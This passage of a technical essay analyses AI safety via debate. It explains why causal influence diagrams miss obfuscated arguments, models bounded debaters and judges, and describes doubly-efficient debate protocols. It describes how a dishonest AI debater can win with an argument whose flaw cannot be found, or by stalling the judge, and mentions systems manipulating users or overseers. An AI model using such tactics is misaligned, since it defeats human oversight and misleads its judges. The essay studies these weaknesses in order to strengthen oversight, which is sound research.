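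The difficulty also affects *iterated amplification*, a related training method that Christiano had developed. A person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model, and a new model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. This method has no opposing debater, but the person may still split the question into parts that the model cannot answer. A bad split can look just like a good one until somebody has worked through the entire tree of subquestions.

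## Why the judge-centred diagram does not show the failure

Everitt and colleagues drew their diagram of debate about eighteen months before Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. The diagram does not show this problem, though its arrows correctly show that the systems see the question, the judge sees the statements, and the rewards depend on the verdict. The main reason is an assumption about how well the players reason. That assumption is part of the definition of a policy, and no arrow represents it. A literature search found no published analysis of obfuscated arguments as a causal game, so the argument here rests on the published definitions.

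### Players who know everything that follows

An information link shows what an agent observes before it chooses, but does not limit what the agent can work out from that observation. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other function from observations to choices has a higher expected utility, and Hammond and colleagues use the same comparison for several agents. The comparison includes every such function, even those that no computer could evaluate in a lifetime.

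A policy can be pictured as a table that lists the agent's choice for each thing it might observe. Suppose an opponent reads a 1,000-letter argument and has to name the flawed step. With a 26-letter alphabet, there are about 10¹⁴¹⁵ possible texts, and the table has a row for each, including the gibberish. One possible table names the right step in every row with a flawed argument. Filling in that table would take an absurd amount of work, but the definition requires only that it exists. It does exist, because the text of an argument determines which of its steps are wrong, just as a number determines its factors.

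This assumption is known as *logical omniscience*. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe it as the assumption that an agent can perform all relevant computations and find out whether any relevant mathematical claim is true, and they attribute it to the dominant theories of rational choice. It also arises in the formal logic of knowledge, where the standard approach treats an agent as knowing whatever holds in every possible world that fits its observations. Theorems hold in every possible world, so the agent knows all of them. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* lists fields in which this describes real agents badly, such as computer security, where an analyst may want to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number.

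A small example brings out the effect on debate. Suppose that a dishonest debater has written out an argument with 1,024 leaves, exactly one of them false. The opponent reads it and names one leaf, and the judge checks that leaf without ever making a mistake. If the leaf is false, the opponent wins and receives 1. If it is true, the opponent loses and receives −1. The diagram is

A → D → J → R

where A is the argument, D the opponent's choice of leaf, J the verdict and R the opponent's reward. A further arrow runs from A to J, because the judge looks up the chosen leaf in the argument.

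Let f(a) be the position of the false leaf in the argument a. If the opponent's policy is to choose f(a) every time, it uses only what the opponent has observed and wins every debate, so its expected reward is 1. If the policy is instead to descend the tree at random, tossing a coin at each of the ten splits, it wins one debate in 1,024, and its expected reward is 2/1,024 − 1, or about −0.998. Both policies fit the same graph, with the same arrows and the same infallible judge. In equilibrium the opponent plays a best reply, and so always finds the false leaf, but a debater with limited computation may have no better policy than choosing at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the practical problem, saying that the opponent can do no better than guess at random against an obfuscated argument.

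The usual measure of how useful information is goes wrong for the same reason. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by observing it before choosing. Suppose we add a node L for the position of the false leaf and let the opponent observe it. By this definition, L has no value of information, because L equals f(A) and the opponent already observes A, so any policy that uses L is equivalent to one that uses A alone. But L is what the honest debater most needs to know. If the debater would otherwise have to guess, learning L would raise its expected reward from −0.998 to 1, almost the entire range.

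Logical omniscience also removes the uncertainty that a dishonest debater needs for an obfuscated argument. Such an argument uses statements that both debaters consider about 50% likely, but an omniscient debater assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement of logic or calculation. Any tree it writes for a false claim will lose. If the systems choose their own answers, neither gains by defending a false one, so solving the model gives the result sought in the 2018 proposal.

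Cryptography offers a close parallel. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) describes a game in which player 1 secretly picks one of two options and seals her choice in an envelope. Player 2 then picks an option, and player 1 either opens the envelope or destroys it. She wins 1 if she opens it and the two choices differ, and loses 1 otherwise. If she picks at random, player 2 matches her half the time, and neither player gains on average.

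The players can replace the envelope with a *commitment scheme*, in which player 1 sends an encrypted string that fixes her choice without revealing it, and later sends the key. In an influence diagram of this version, an information link runs from the string to player 2's decision. Each string corresponds to exactly one choice, so a player 2 with unlimited computing power can work out the choice and win every time. A player 2 with realistic computing power learns nothing useful from the string and still wins only half the games. Halpern and colleagues note that a player with unlimited computing power has complete information in the encrypted game, even though the encryption is meant to hide the choice as the envelope did. Like the realistic player 2, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has all the information but almost no way to use it.

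Influence diagrams can represent facts a debater has not seen, but the basic notation has no symbol for an answer the debater cannot work out from what they have seen. Suppose an argument depends on whether it rained in Lisbon on a certain day in 1740, and neither debater has a record of it. Even unlimited computation would not settle the question, and a diagram can show this by making the rain a chance node with no information link to either debater. In the physics puzzles, the debaters knew the wording of the problem and the laws of mechanics, which together fixed the answers to the subquestions. Leaving out an information link would misdescribe those debates, because the honest debater reads every word of the argument.

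### No variable for the correct answer

The diagram of debate also has no node for the truth. In the 2019 paper's diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, there are nodes for the question, the answer and the state of the world, and the reward depends on whether the answer fits that state. In debate, the reward depends on the judge's verdict instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that there is "no guarantee that the winning answer is correct", but without a variable for the correct answer, the diagram cannot represent how often the verdict is right.

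Suppose one judge of yes-or-no questions always picks the system with the correct answer, and another always picks the system with the wrong answer. Both toss a coin if the two systems agree. Suppose also that system 2 answers correctly half the time. Under the first judge, system 1 expects a reward of 0.5 if it answers correctly, because it wins whenever system 2 is wrong and breaks even on average when they agree. If it answers wrongly, it expects −0.5. Under the second judge, it expects −0.5 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one. Training would therefore make system 1 honest under the first judge and dishonest under the second. Yet both cases have the same diagram, provided that it includes the optional arrow from the question to the verdict. In both, system 1 has an incentive to influence the verdict, and its choice of answer can change its expected reward by one point.

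The graphical criteria for incentives cannot separate these cases because they test only what a graph's structure permits. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), on which the debate diagram draws, gives tests for whether a graph "admits" an incentive, meaning that at least one way of filling in the probabilities would produce it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a path is enough by constructing such a set of probabilities. The path through the verdict therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. Its strength, and whether it favours honesty, depend on numbers that the graph leaves out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help with comparisons such as the relative strength of different incentives.

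The outcome of a debate depends on the relative strength of the two sides. Each system has one path to its reward, and the two paths mirror each other, so the criterion gives the same result for the honest debater as for the dishonest one. The 2018 proposal depends on the honest side having the easier task, but the graph gives no evidence for or against this, because swapping the labels "honest" and "dishonest" leaves the graph unchanged.

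The single-decision criteria require holding one system's policy fixed, which also removes the competition that debate depends on. An analyst can ask whether system 1 could gain by misleading the judge against this particular opponent, but not whether training would have produced an opponent that stopped it. In 2023 Hammond and colleagues named extending the criteria to several agents as an important next step, because many safety proposals involve more than one.

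One can easily add a node T for the correct answer, with an arrow from the question, and calculate the probability that the verdict agrees with T. Anyone who wants to know whether debate works should do this, but the extra node does not by itself show the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the example with 1,024 leaves, the verdict agrees with T in every debate if the opponent has unlimited computing power and in about 0.1% of debates if the opponent guesses. The model with T can represent either result, and the players' computing power determines which is correct.

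### Drawing every step

The single-step diagram merges each system's statements into one node, which hides much of the structure of a debate, including who splits a claim, who chooses which part to follow, and which parts nobody examines. These details can change the result. In the 2018 digit game, the honest player did much better when the liar had to commit to a label at the start, but the diagram is the same with or without this rule. Irving and colleagues explain that declaring the argument in advance reduces the range of arguments that have to be covered.

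The hidden structure matters even more in recursive debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such protocols exist because an AI system may be able to check a computation in a short form, while the form a human could check is too long for the system to write out. The debaters therefore use the short form to guide them along one limited path through the long form, down to something a human can judge. If claims are split in two at each of ten levels, the full tree contains 2,046 subclaims below the original claim. The debaters state 20 of them, and the judge checks one. If the honest debater cannot tell which branch to follow, the flaw is almost certainly in a part of the tree that the debate never reaches.

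An obvious remedy is to draw every move:

F → S1 → B1 → S2 → B2 → … → S10 → B10 → J → R

Here F is the false claim, each S is a split by the dishonest debater, each B is the opponent's choice of which half to challenge, J is the verdict on the final leaf and R is the opponent's reward. Both debaters see all earlier moves. This diagram represents a recursive debate far better, but solving it still does not reveal the failure.

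For games with several steps, theorists usually look for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' policies are best replies in every part of the game that could stand alone as a game, including parts that play never reaches. This excludes empty threats. In Hammond and colleagues' example with two robots, one robot's policy includes a response that would give it a utility of 5 when it could have had 6, so the policy is ruled out. When players see every move, one can find such an equilibrium by *backward induction*, solving the last decision first and working back to the beginning.

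At the last split in the debate, the opponent chooses between two leaves, one of which is false. An unlimited opponent knows which one, challenges it and wins. One split earlier, the opponent therefore wins if it challenges a false claim and loses if it challenges a true one, because everything below a true claim is also true. Again, exactly one of the two claims is false, and the opponent knows which. The same reasoning applies at each earlier split, up to F. Since F is false, the opponent has a winning policy from the start.

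A real debater can do the last step of this calculation, because it involves checking only two leaves. But each earlier step doubles the work, even if the debater can foresee how all the claims will split. Playing the last two splits perfectly by this method requires checking four leaves, the last ten require 1,024, and the last thirty require about a billion. The dishonest debater has to make only one more split for each doubling. Drawing the steps shows where a bounded debater gets stuck, but the equilibrium calculation assumes that no debater gets stuck.

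Merging the nodes is not the main fault. The original diagram, by Everitt and colleagues, already gave each system a series of statements, and unlimited players would find the flaw in the argument there too.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

Influence diagrams are better suited to detecting manipulation. *Agent Incentives* uses as a main example a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks on them. In the diagram, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The system can earn more reward by changing those opinions, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the user's opinions, and with it the incentive to change them.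 They likewise describe the fear that an advanced system might manipulate its human overseer in terms of an incentive to control the overseer's behaviour.

A debater that wins by sounding confident fits this pattern. The fault is in how the judge responds to the statements, and the diagram shows that response as an arrow the designer can inspect. With an obfuscated argument, the designer finds nothing wrong at that arrow, because the judge reads a leaf, ignores the tone and correctly decides whether it is true. The designer also cannot remove the path through the verdict, because neither debater can earn a reward any other way.

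A more accurate judge does not help either. The table gives the honest debater's chance of winning the argument with 1,024 leaves under the infallible judge and under one who misjudges a leaf one time in five, at random.

| Judge | Honest debater always finds the false leaf | Honest debater picks a leaf at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right about 80% of leaves | 80% | 20% |
| Right about every leaf | 100% | 0.1% |

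A better judge removes every remaining error if the debater can find the false leaf, but makes the results worse if the debater has to guess. A debater that guesses nearly always challenges a true leaf, so it wins mainly when the judge wrongly rejects that leaf, which a perfect judge never does.

The error comes after the check, when the judge applies the verdict on one leaf to the whole claim. This is reasonable if the opponent has picked the weakest point in the argument, but if the opponent was guessing, one true leaf out of 1,024 is hardly evidence for the claim. The judge can't tell from the leaf which case it is. Screening judges for attention and reasoning, as Barnes and Christiano did, makes the check more reliable but doesn't make it safer to infer the whole claim from one leaf.

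Real debates can have both problems at once, and the overall rate of correct verdicts does not separate them. Scoring the judges on the final leaf alone would help. If they are often wrong there, better judges or clearer language may help. If they are right about the leaves and the wrong side still wins, the fault lies in how the debate reached those leaves.

### What the 2019 diagrams can still establish

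The 2020 discovery did not refute anything in the 2019 paper. Everitt and colleagues had written that concerns about bounded rationality, and about inputs designed to trip up an imperfect system, "do not show up prominently" in an analysis of a rational agent's incentives. They presented the diagrams as an accessible introduction and as a way to study incentives "before getting into the details of training". Their idealisation was also common. The 2018 PSPACE theorem likewise assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, and logical omniscience is a standard assumption in theories of rational choice.

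They left out the details to see what behaviour to expect from increasingly intelligent agents. On that view, the model might become more accurate as debaters improve. That is doubtful for obfuscated arguments. A debater with a thousand times more computing power can check about a thousand times more leaves, but the dishonest debater can cancel this gain with ten more splits. This requires stating only 20 more subclaims, because the debate follows a single branch. Greater ability would solve the problem only if it brought a better method than searching, as a deeper understanding of mechanics might in the physics puzzles. The diagrams give no reason to expect that the honest debater would get such a method and the dishonest debater would find no way round it.

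Other conclusions drawn from the diagrams do not depend on players having unlimited computation. *Agent Incentives* proves that an agent cannot gain through a variable when no path leads through it to the agent's utility, and the proof holds for any policy. If a designer removes a path, as in the recommender example, the result therefore also applies to systems with limited computation, provided that the diagram is accurate. Only conclusions that depend on best play are in doubt, including the central one for debate, that the honest system will expose the lie. To test that conclusion, a modeller has to specify what the players can compute. Hammond and colleagues remark that causal games can also represent boundedly rational agents.

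## Adding limited computation to the modelled game

A model of debate can show the harm that obfuscated arguments do only if it drops the assumption of logical omniscience. Different ways of dropping it lead to different predictions, as a small game shows. In the game, a dishonest debater defends a false claim with an argument that has four leaves, exactly one of them false, like the logical argument built from the statements A, B and C. The honest opponent may challenge one leaf, which the judge then checks without error. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1.

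### A hidden node for the flaw

The quickest change is to add a chance node L for the position of the false leaf, with a probability of 1/4 for each leaf and no information link to either debater:

D → J ← L, with J → R

D, J and R again stand for the opponent's choice of leaf, the verdict and the opponent's reward. The opponent refutes the claim only if D = L. Its choice cannot depend on L, so every policy, fixed or random, succeeds one time in four. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification to explain the problem, with one false subclaim in a set and neither debater able to do better than guess which one it is.

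The result depends on how the judge treats a claim that survives the challenge. If an unrefuted claim wins, the dishonest debater scores 1 three times in four and −1 the other time, an average of 0.5. With N leaves, the average is 1 − 2/N. A debater with a true claim and four true leaves would score 1, so honesty still does better, but only by 0.5. With 1,024 leaves, the difference is about 0.002, and almost any other advantage of the false answer would outweigh it in training.

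If unrefuted claims lose, the dishonest debater always earns −1, but so does an honest debater with four true leaves, because the judge checks only one of them and the other three remain open. A claim can then win only if the judge can check all of it, and people hardly need debate for such claims. The modeller therefore faces the burden-of-proof dilemma from the physics debates, since letting unrefuted claims win gives up soundness and making them lose gives up completeness.

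A judge could compromise by accepting unrefuted claims 60% of the time. True claims would then win 60% of debates and false ones 45% (three quarters of 60%). The two rates fall on opposite sides of one half, which barely satisfies the definitions of completeness and soundness. The compromise fails for longer arguments. With 1,024 leaves, the judge's acceptance rate would have to lie between 50% and 50.05%, and it would take millions of debates to tell true claims from false ones. Checking all 1,024 leaves would be far quicker. Changing the rewards can avoid the dilemma for some arguments, as the prover-estimator protocol of 2025 does.

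The hidden node shows the failure but misdescribes the debate. According to Everitt and colleagues, a diagram should have a path from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y. Nobody can move the false leaf of a logical argument without rewriting the text, so an accurate diagram needs an arrow from the argument to L. With that arrow, an opponent with unlimited computation can win every time, as before.

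The modeller also has to supply the figure of 1/4 by hand. An opponent with time to examine one leaf before challenging would do better, but the model does not show how much better.

One can defend the hidden node as representing a debater's beliefs. Halpern and Pass (2014) take this approach in *Algorithmic Rationality* with a player who has to say whether a given number is prime. In their model, nature chooses whether the number counts as prime or composite, with probabilities that match the player's beliefs. They acknowledge that the number is in fact one or the other.

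Halpern and colleagues, whose commitment game replaced a sealed envelope with an encrypted string, give a stricter condition under which hidden information can stand for hard computation. Applied to debate, it concerns the texts that a dishonest debater produces. Let Xₙ be a random text with its flaw in one position and Yₙ a random text with its flaw in another, where n measures the length of the texts. The two are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every randomised polynomial-time program P,

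|Pr[P(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[P(Yₙ) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a simple game properly represents an encrypted one, situations that a player cannot tell apart in the simple game are computationally indistinguishable in the encrypted game. Every Nash equilibrium of the simple game then has a counterpart among polynomial-time players, provided that one ignores negligible gains.

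For commitment schemes, the condition follows from standard assumptions in cryptography. Nobody has shown that it holds for arguments about physics, where an expert might learn to recognise where flaws usually occur. Whether it holds also depends on how the dishonest debater behaves. Halpern and colleagues note that a player who encrypts her choice with predictable digits may reveal it. Similarly, a dishonest debater who always put the weak step in the second half of an argument would soon be easy to beat.

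### Limits on which policies exist

A modeller can instead keep the accurate diagram and limit which policies the players can use. The diagram is again A → D → J → R with an extra arrow from A to J, where A is now the whole argument. Suppose the opponent can examine k leaves before it challenges one. If it finds the false leaf, it challenges it. Otherwise, it guesses among the rest. If the argument has N leaves and k is less than N, the opponent wins with probability (k + 1)/N.

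| Leaves the opponent can examine first | Chance of winning | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 |

All four rows have the same graph. Unlike the hidden node, this model shows what extra computation is worth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such limits into their definition of a debate protocol, which consists of two finite sets of strategies and a verifier that turns the exchange of messages into a payoff between −1 and 1. The strategies might be all the language models of a certain architecture and size. The paper measures computation relatively, by allowing an honest debater's strategy to consult its opponent's strategy a limited number of times and do a little computation of its own. The question is then whether honesty takes much more computation than dishonesty, which matters more for two evenly matched AI systems than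 the absolute amount either takes.

In their game, the payoff is an average over randomly chosen questions. Without an average, a limit on computation would have little effect, because for any single argument, one of the four policies such as "always challenge leaf 1.1" is perfect and requires no computation. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a player who receives a long random number and can either say whether it is prime or take a small safe payment. If testing the number requires too much computation, the best program always takes the payment. But for one known number, the best program just prints the right answer.

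A polynomial-time limit has no meaning for a game of fixed size, so Halpern and colleagues use an infinite sequence of ever larger games. Even then there may be no best polynomial-time strategy, because a player could always run slightly longer and decrypt slightly more. Their equilibrium therefore ignores negligible gains. A finite set of strategies avoids this problem, because at least one of them is always a best reply.

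Limiting the policies leaves the arrows unchanged but can invalidate conclusions drawn from them. Suppose the opponent also receives a hint H, which correctly names the half of the argument that contains the false leaf. Like the false leaf's exact position, H has no value of information by the standard test, because the argument determines it. But if the opponent cannot examine any leaves, H raises its chance of winning from 25% to 50%. Hammond and colleagues point out that analysts can often delete irrelevant information links before solving a game, but deleting this one would halve the opponent's chance of winning. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) defines a separate quantity for agents that have to compute, the "value of computational information".

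Koller and Milch's test for *strategic relevance* has a similar problem. It indicates whether an agent needs to know another agent's policy to choose well. By this test, the opponent in the four-leaf game can ignore the dishonest debater's policy, because the opponent reads the resulting argument. This is true of an unlimited opponent, which can choose the best reply to each text separately. A bounded debater has to use one program that fits within its computation limit for all texts, so it matters which texts are common. If leaf 2.1 is the false one in 40% of arguments and each other leaf in 20%, an opponent that cannot examine any leaves should always challenge 2.1. This improves its expected reward from −0.5 to −0.2, but the opponent has to know the dishonest debater's policy to do it.

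Hammond and colleagues' *structural causal games* can represent such limits. In these games, each chance variable is a fixed function of its parents and an independent random input, so a modeller can include the equation L = f(A). A *mechanised* version adds a node for every decision rule, which is the policy an agent uses for one decision. A *rationality relation* lists the rules an agent may adopt given the rest of the game, usually its best replies.

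For boundedly rational agents, Hammond and colleagues suggest allowing any rule whose expected utility is within some ε of the best. This works poorly for the four-leaf game. The best possible reward is 1 and a guessing opponent expects −0.5, so ε would have to be 1.5 to allow guessing. The model would then also allow every better policy, so it would not predict which policy the opponent uses.

Restricting the set of decision rules works better. Hammond and colleagues do this in a case study of British home insurance, where a regulator proposed to stop insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In the original game, two insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. Under the restriction, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, and a customer's average benefit falls from £52 to about £23. The modeller can draw this restriction by deleting the arrows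 from the customer's current insurer to the prices. A limit on computation can't be drawn this way because the bounded debater still reads the argument, so the modeller has to list the permitted rules alongside the graph. Hammond and colleagues also proved their graphical test of relevance for best replies, and a different rationality relation needs its own test. They outline how to derive one by identifying the probabilities that determine the agent's choice.

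Structural causal games also separate changes that agents can adapt to from changes that come after they have fixed their policies. This distinction affects estimates of what extra computation would achieve. Suppose an opponent that could previously only guess can now examine one leaf. If the dishonest debater's arguments stay the same, the opponent's chance of winning rises from 25% to 50%. But a dishonest debater that can adapt will split every leaf once more, which brings the chance back to 2/8, or 25%. An experiment that gave honest debaters more computing time against a stored collection of arguments would therefore overestimate the benefit.

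### A price on computation

Economists have also modelled limited reasoning by reducing a player's payoff as the player reasons more. In Halpern and Pass's introductory example, a player sees a random odd number and wins $2 for correctly saying whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, or takes $1 for giving up. In standard game theory, the only equilibrium is to work out the answer, however long the number is, but most people would give up if the number were long enough.

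Halpern and Pass therefore have each player choose a program instead of a strategy. The program takes the player's private information as input and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each program on each input, and this number can represent running time, memory or the length of the program. Each player's utility depends on everybody's actions and can also depend on the complexity of everybody's programs.

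In the four-leaf game, suppose the opponent loses p from its reward for each leaf it examines, and an unrefuted claim wins. If the opponent searches until it knows where the flaw is, it examines one leaf a quarter of the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise, because if the first three are true, the fourth must be false. It examines 2.25 leaves on average, so its expected reward is 1 − 2.25p. Guessing immediately gives an expected reward of −0.5. Searching is better than guessing immediately if p is below 2/3, and stopping the search partway is never better than both of these strategies.

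With N leaves, the honest debater searches only if p is below 4/(N + 2). When p is 0.1, it searches an argument with four leaves and always wins, but it does not search one with 64 leaves, so it wins only one debate in 64. The dishonest debater can prevent the search by splitting its argument to six levels instead of two. The model thus explains why an honest debater that could find the flaw may decide not to look for it.

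Subtracting a penalty for computation from the payoffs would suit a training scheme that penalises long reasoning, but debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it has no such penalty. If each system has a fixed amount of computing time, it is more accurate to restrict the strategies it can choose from.

Deducting from players' payoffs for the computation they use can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where the only standard equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If the deduction is larger for a random choice than for a fixed one, each player does better by switching to the fixed move that beats the other's most likely move. Two fixed moves are not an equilibrium either, because at least one player could gain by changing.

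The same can happen in debate if the dishonest debater can choose where to put the flaw and the opponent can only guess where it is. An opponent that always challenges the same leaf will never find the flaw, because the dishonest debater will put it elsewhere. But if the dishonest debater always uses the same position, the opponent will learn to challenge it. Both therefore have to randomise, and if the game penalises randomising, there is no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty.

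In Halpern and Pass's model, running a program reduces a player's utility, but finding out which program is best does not. Halpern and Pass consider this reasonable for players with enough experience of the game. In debate, it leaves out part of the difficulty. If a quick way to find flaws in mechanics arguments exists, a player in this model uses it, even if no physicist has discovered it. Restricting the strategy sets has the same weakness, because in equilibrium each debater still uses the best strategy in its set, whether or not training would find it. Halpern and Pass note that the complexity function can include the difficulty of searching for a new strategy, but the modeller would have to estimate that difficulty.

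### A judge who runs out of patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) modelled debates in which the judge has limited patience, a year before Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. In its *feature debates*, the world is a long list of features, and the question concerns some function f of them. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature. Both debaters see the entire list, while the judge hears only N arguments from each side and then forms the best estimate of f from the revealed features.

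A dishonest debater can exploit this by stalling. Suppose an engineer correctly says that a bridge is safe. The opponent points out that the builders received a batch of faulty bolts, and the engineer has to reply that they sent the bolts back. The opponent then raises another worry. To model this, Kovařík and Carey multiply f by a function S(x, y) of two further features, where x stands for an unlikely problem and y for an equally unlikely solution. S is 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and otherwise it is 1.

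At first, neither x nor y affects the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals that x = 1, the estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use an argument to reveal that y = 1. With d such pairs, the dishonest debater can waste d rounds. In a stronger version, the honest debater has to reveal several features to answer one objection. If the judge runs out of patience before these exchanges end, the judge decides based on a superficial impression.

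In both stalling and obfuscation, the dishonest debater can use a little effort to create much more work for the honest one, and wins because the debate ends too soon. But an honest debater facing stalling knows the answer to every objection and lacks only the time to give it, while one facing an obfuscated argument may have plenty of time to speak but cannot say which step is wrong.

The remedies differ too. Kovařík and Carey prove that a feature debate gives the right answer if each side can present as many arguments as there are relevant features, because the honest debater can then reveal them all. But more rounds do not help a debater that cannot tell which branch of an obfuscated argument to follow. The structured recursion that Barnes and colleagues introduced limits stalling by keeping the debate on one disputed point, but obfuscated arguments still work under it.

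Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak substantially changes their rewards, the debate is probably far from the truth. A small change doesn't show that the debate is close to the truth, though. One of their examples is a true claim that many features must all support. If the judge's patience runs out before the honest debater can reveal them all, the judge can end up completely wrong whichever side speaks first.

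Suppose that a claim is true only if four features all hold, that the judge initially considers each one 50% likely, and that limited patience restricts each side to three arguments. The judge's probability for the claim starts at 1/16 and doubles with each favourable feature. If all four hold, an honest debater can raise it only to 1/2 while the opponent talks about something else. If one does not hold, an honest opponent reveals that feature and wins. In this model, a true claim that needs a long argument is therefore at a disadvantage, while a false one is easily defeated because the debaters can find any flaw. One extension that Kovařík and Carey suggest is to give two debaters the same search program but different amounts of computation.

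### What each model predicts

The table compares a false claim that rests on three true leaves and one false leaf with a true claim that rests on four true leaves. An unrefuted claim wins unless a row gives a different rule.

| Model | False claim with a hidden flaw | True claim with a long argument |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited debaters | always loses | always wins |
| Hidden node, unrefuted claims win | wins 75% of debates | always wins |
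| Hidden node, unrefuted claims lose | always loses | always loses |
| Opponent can examine k leaves | wins 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of debates for k = 0, 1, 2 or 3 | always wins |
| Opponent pays p for each leaf it examines | wins 75% of debates if p is above 2/3, none if p is below | always wins |
| Feature debate with three arguments for each side | always loses | leaves the judge at 50% |

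## The 2024 protocols: write out the whole argument, or test the opponent's competence

In the four-leaf game, an opponent that can examine three leaves before it challenges one always finds the false leaf. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol that puts every honest debater in this position by restricting debate to arguments the honest debater can examine in full. They posted it in November 2023, presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2024, and called it *doubly-efficient debate* because the judge and the honest debater can both work quickly. For arguments too long to examine in full, a follow-up post in June 2024 proposed testing whether a debater can solve the subproblems its argument relies on.

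### One wrong step

The protocol applies to tasks that a person with unlimited patience could check by following written instructions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Much of this is routine, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement.

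The model represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. A debater consults the oracle by using what it learned in training to predict what a person would answer. A real person answers the judge's queries, so only those queries take up human time.

The black box is also why the protocol needs two debaters. Complexity theorists have proved that a single untrusted system can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But that theorem relies on an exact mathematical definition of the task, and it fails for computations that query a black box.

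Suppose that carrying out the instructions takes T steps. The debate then follows the pattern of cross-examination. Debater A writes out every step, including its predictions of human judgement, and debater B names one it says is wrong. The judge checks that step against the earlier results it depends on, asking a human at most one question. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins otherwise.

If A's answer is correct, A can write an honest transcript, and any step that B names will pass the check. If A's answer is wrong, B carries out the instructions itself, compares the two transcripts, and names the first step where they differ. A's version of that step must be wrong, because all the earlier steps agree. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation.

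For a computation of T steps, the honest debater does work proportional to T log T, while the number of human queries is constant, however large T is. The logarithm appears because keeping track of one's place in the computation takes about log T bits. For a million steps, the honest debater performs roughly 20 million basic operations and a human answers one question, where they might otherwise have had to answer a million. A can also start by writing out a proposed solution, such as a research plan with reasons for each part, and the two sides then debate the steps of checking it.

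Barnes and Christiano had suggested that a model imitating a human checker could replace the debate in such cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, gives a reason to hold the debate anyway. The imitator's result may depend on a million predictions of human judgement, and it is unclear why anyone should trust them unchecked. In a debate, B gains by exposing a bad prediction, and a human can settle the dispute by answering one question.

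### When people disagree

Two careful readers may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In the full version of the protocol, the oracle therefore answers yes with some probability, for instance 75% if three raters in four would say yes. A claims that the whole procedure would end in a yes at least two thirds of the time, and B disputes this. They go through the procedure one step at a time:

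1. A states the probability that this step comes out as yes, given the results so far.
2. A copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If what remains is no greater than A's stated probability, the step counts as a yes, and otherwise as a no.
4. B either lets the debate continue or aborts it, which means accusing A of stating a wrong probability.

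If B aborts, the judge puts the disputed question to many people. A wins if its stated probability is close enough to the share who say yes, and loses otherwise. If B never aborts, the result of the last step decides the debate.

The joint draw stops either side from choosing the results. Suppose A states a probability of 0.75 and the copies pick 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the step counts as a yes. If A's copy always picks 0, the remainder is B's number, which is still random if B is honest. The remainder is uniform as long as one side picks its number honestly at random and the other side cannot see it first. A can then influence the outcome only by misstating probabilities, and B can challenge that.

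B cannot detect very small misstatements, though, and over many steps they might add up. The theorem therefore limits how far small errors can spread. Let M be the procedure, x its input, and O and O′ two oracles that may differ slightly in their probabilities. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every x and every O′,

|Pr[M(x) = 1 with O] − Pr[M(x) = 1 with O′]| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

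Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting the average of many people's answers with their XOR, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose that 1,000 people are all certain to say no, and that each person's probability of saying yes then rises from 0 to 0.001. If the procedure reports the answer of one person chosen at random, its probability of reporting yes also rises to 0.001. If it reports the XOR, that probability rises to (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰)/2, or about 0.43. K is therefore about 1 for the first procedure and more than 430 for the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic that one person's error can reverse. A related condition, called stability, is central to the 2025 protocol.

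With this condition, an honest A with a correct claim wins at least three fifths of the time, and a dishonest A with a false claim wins at most two fifths. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean, with slightly different constants.

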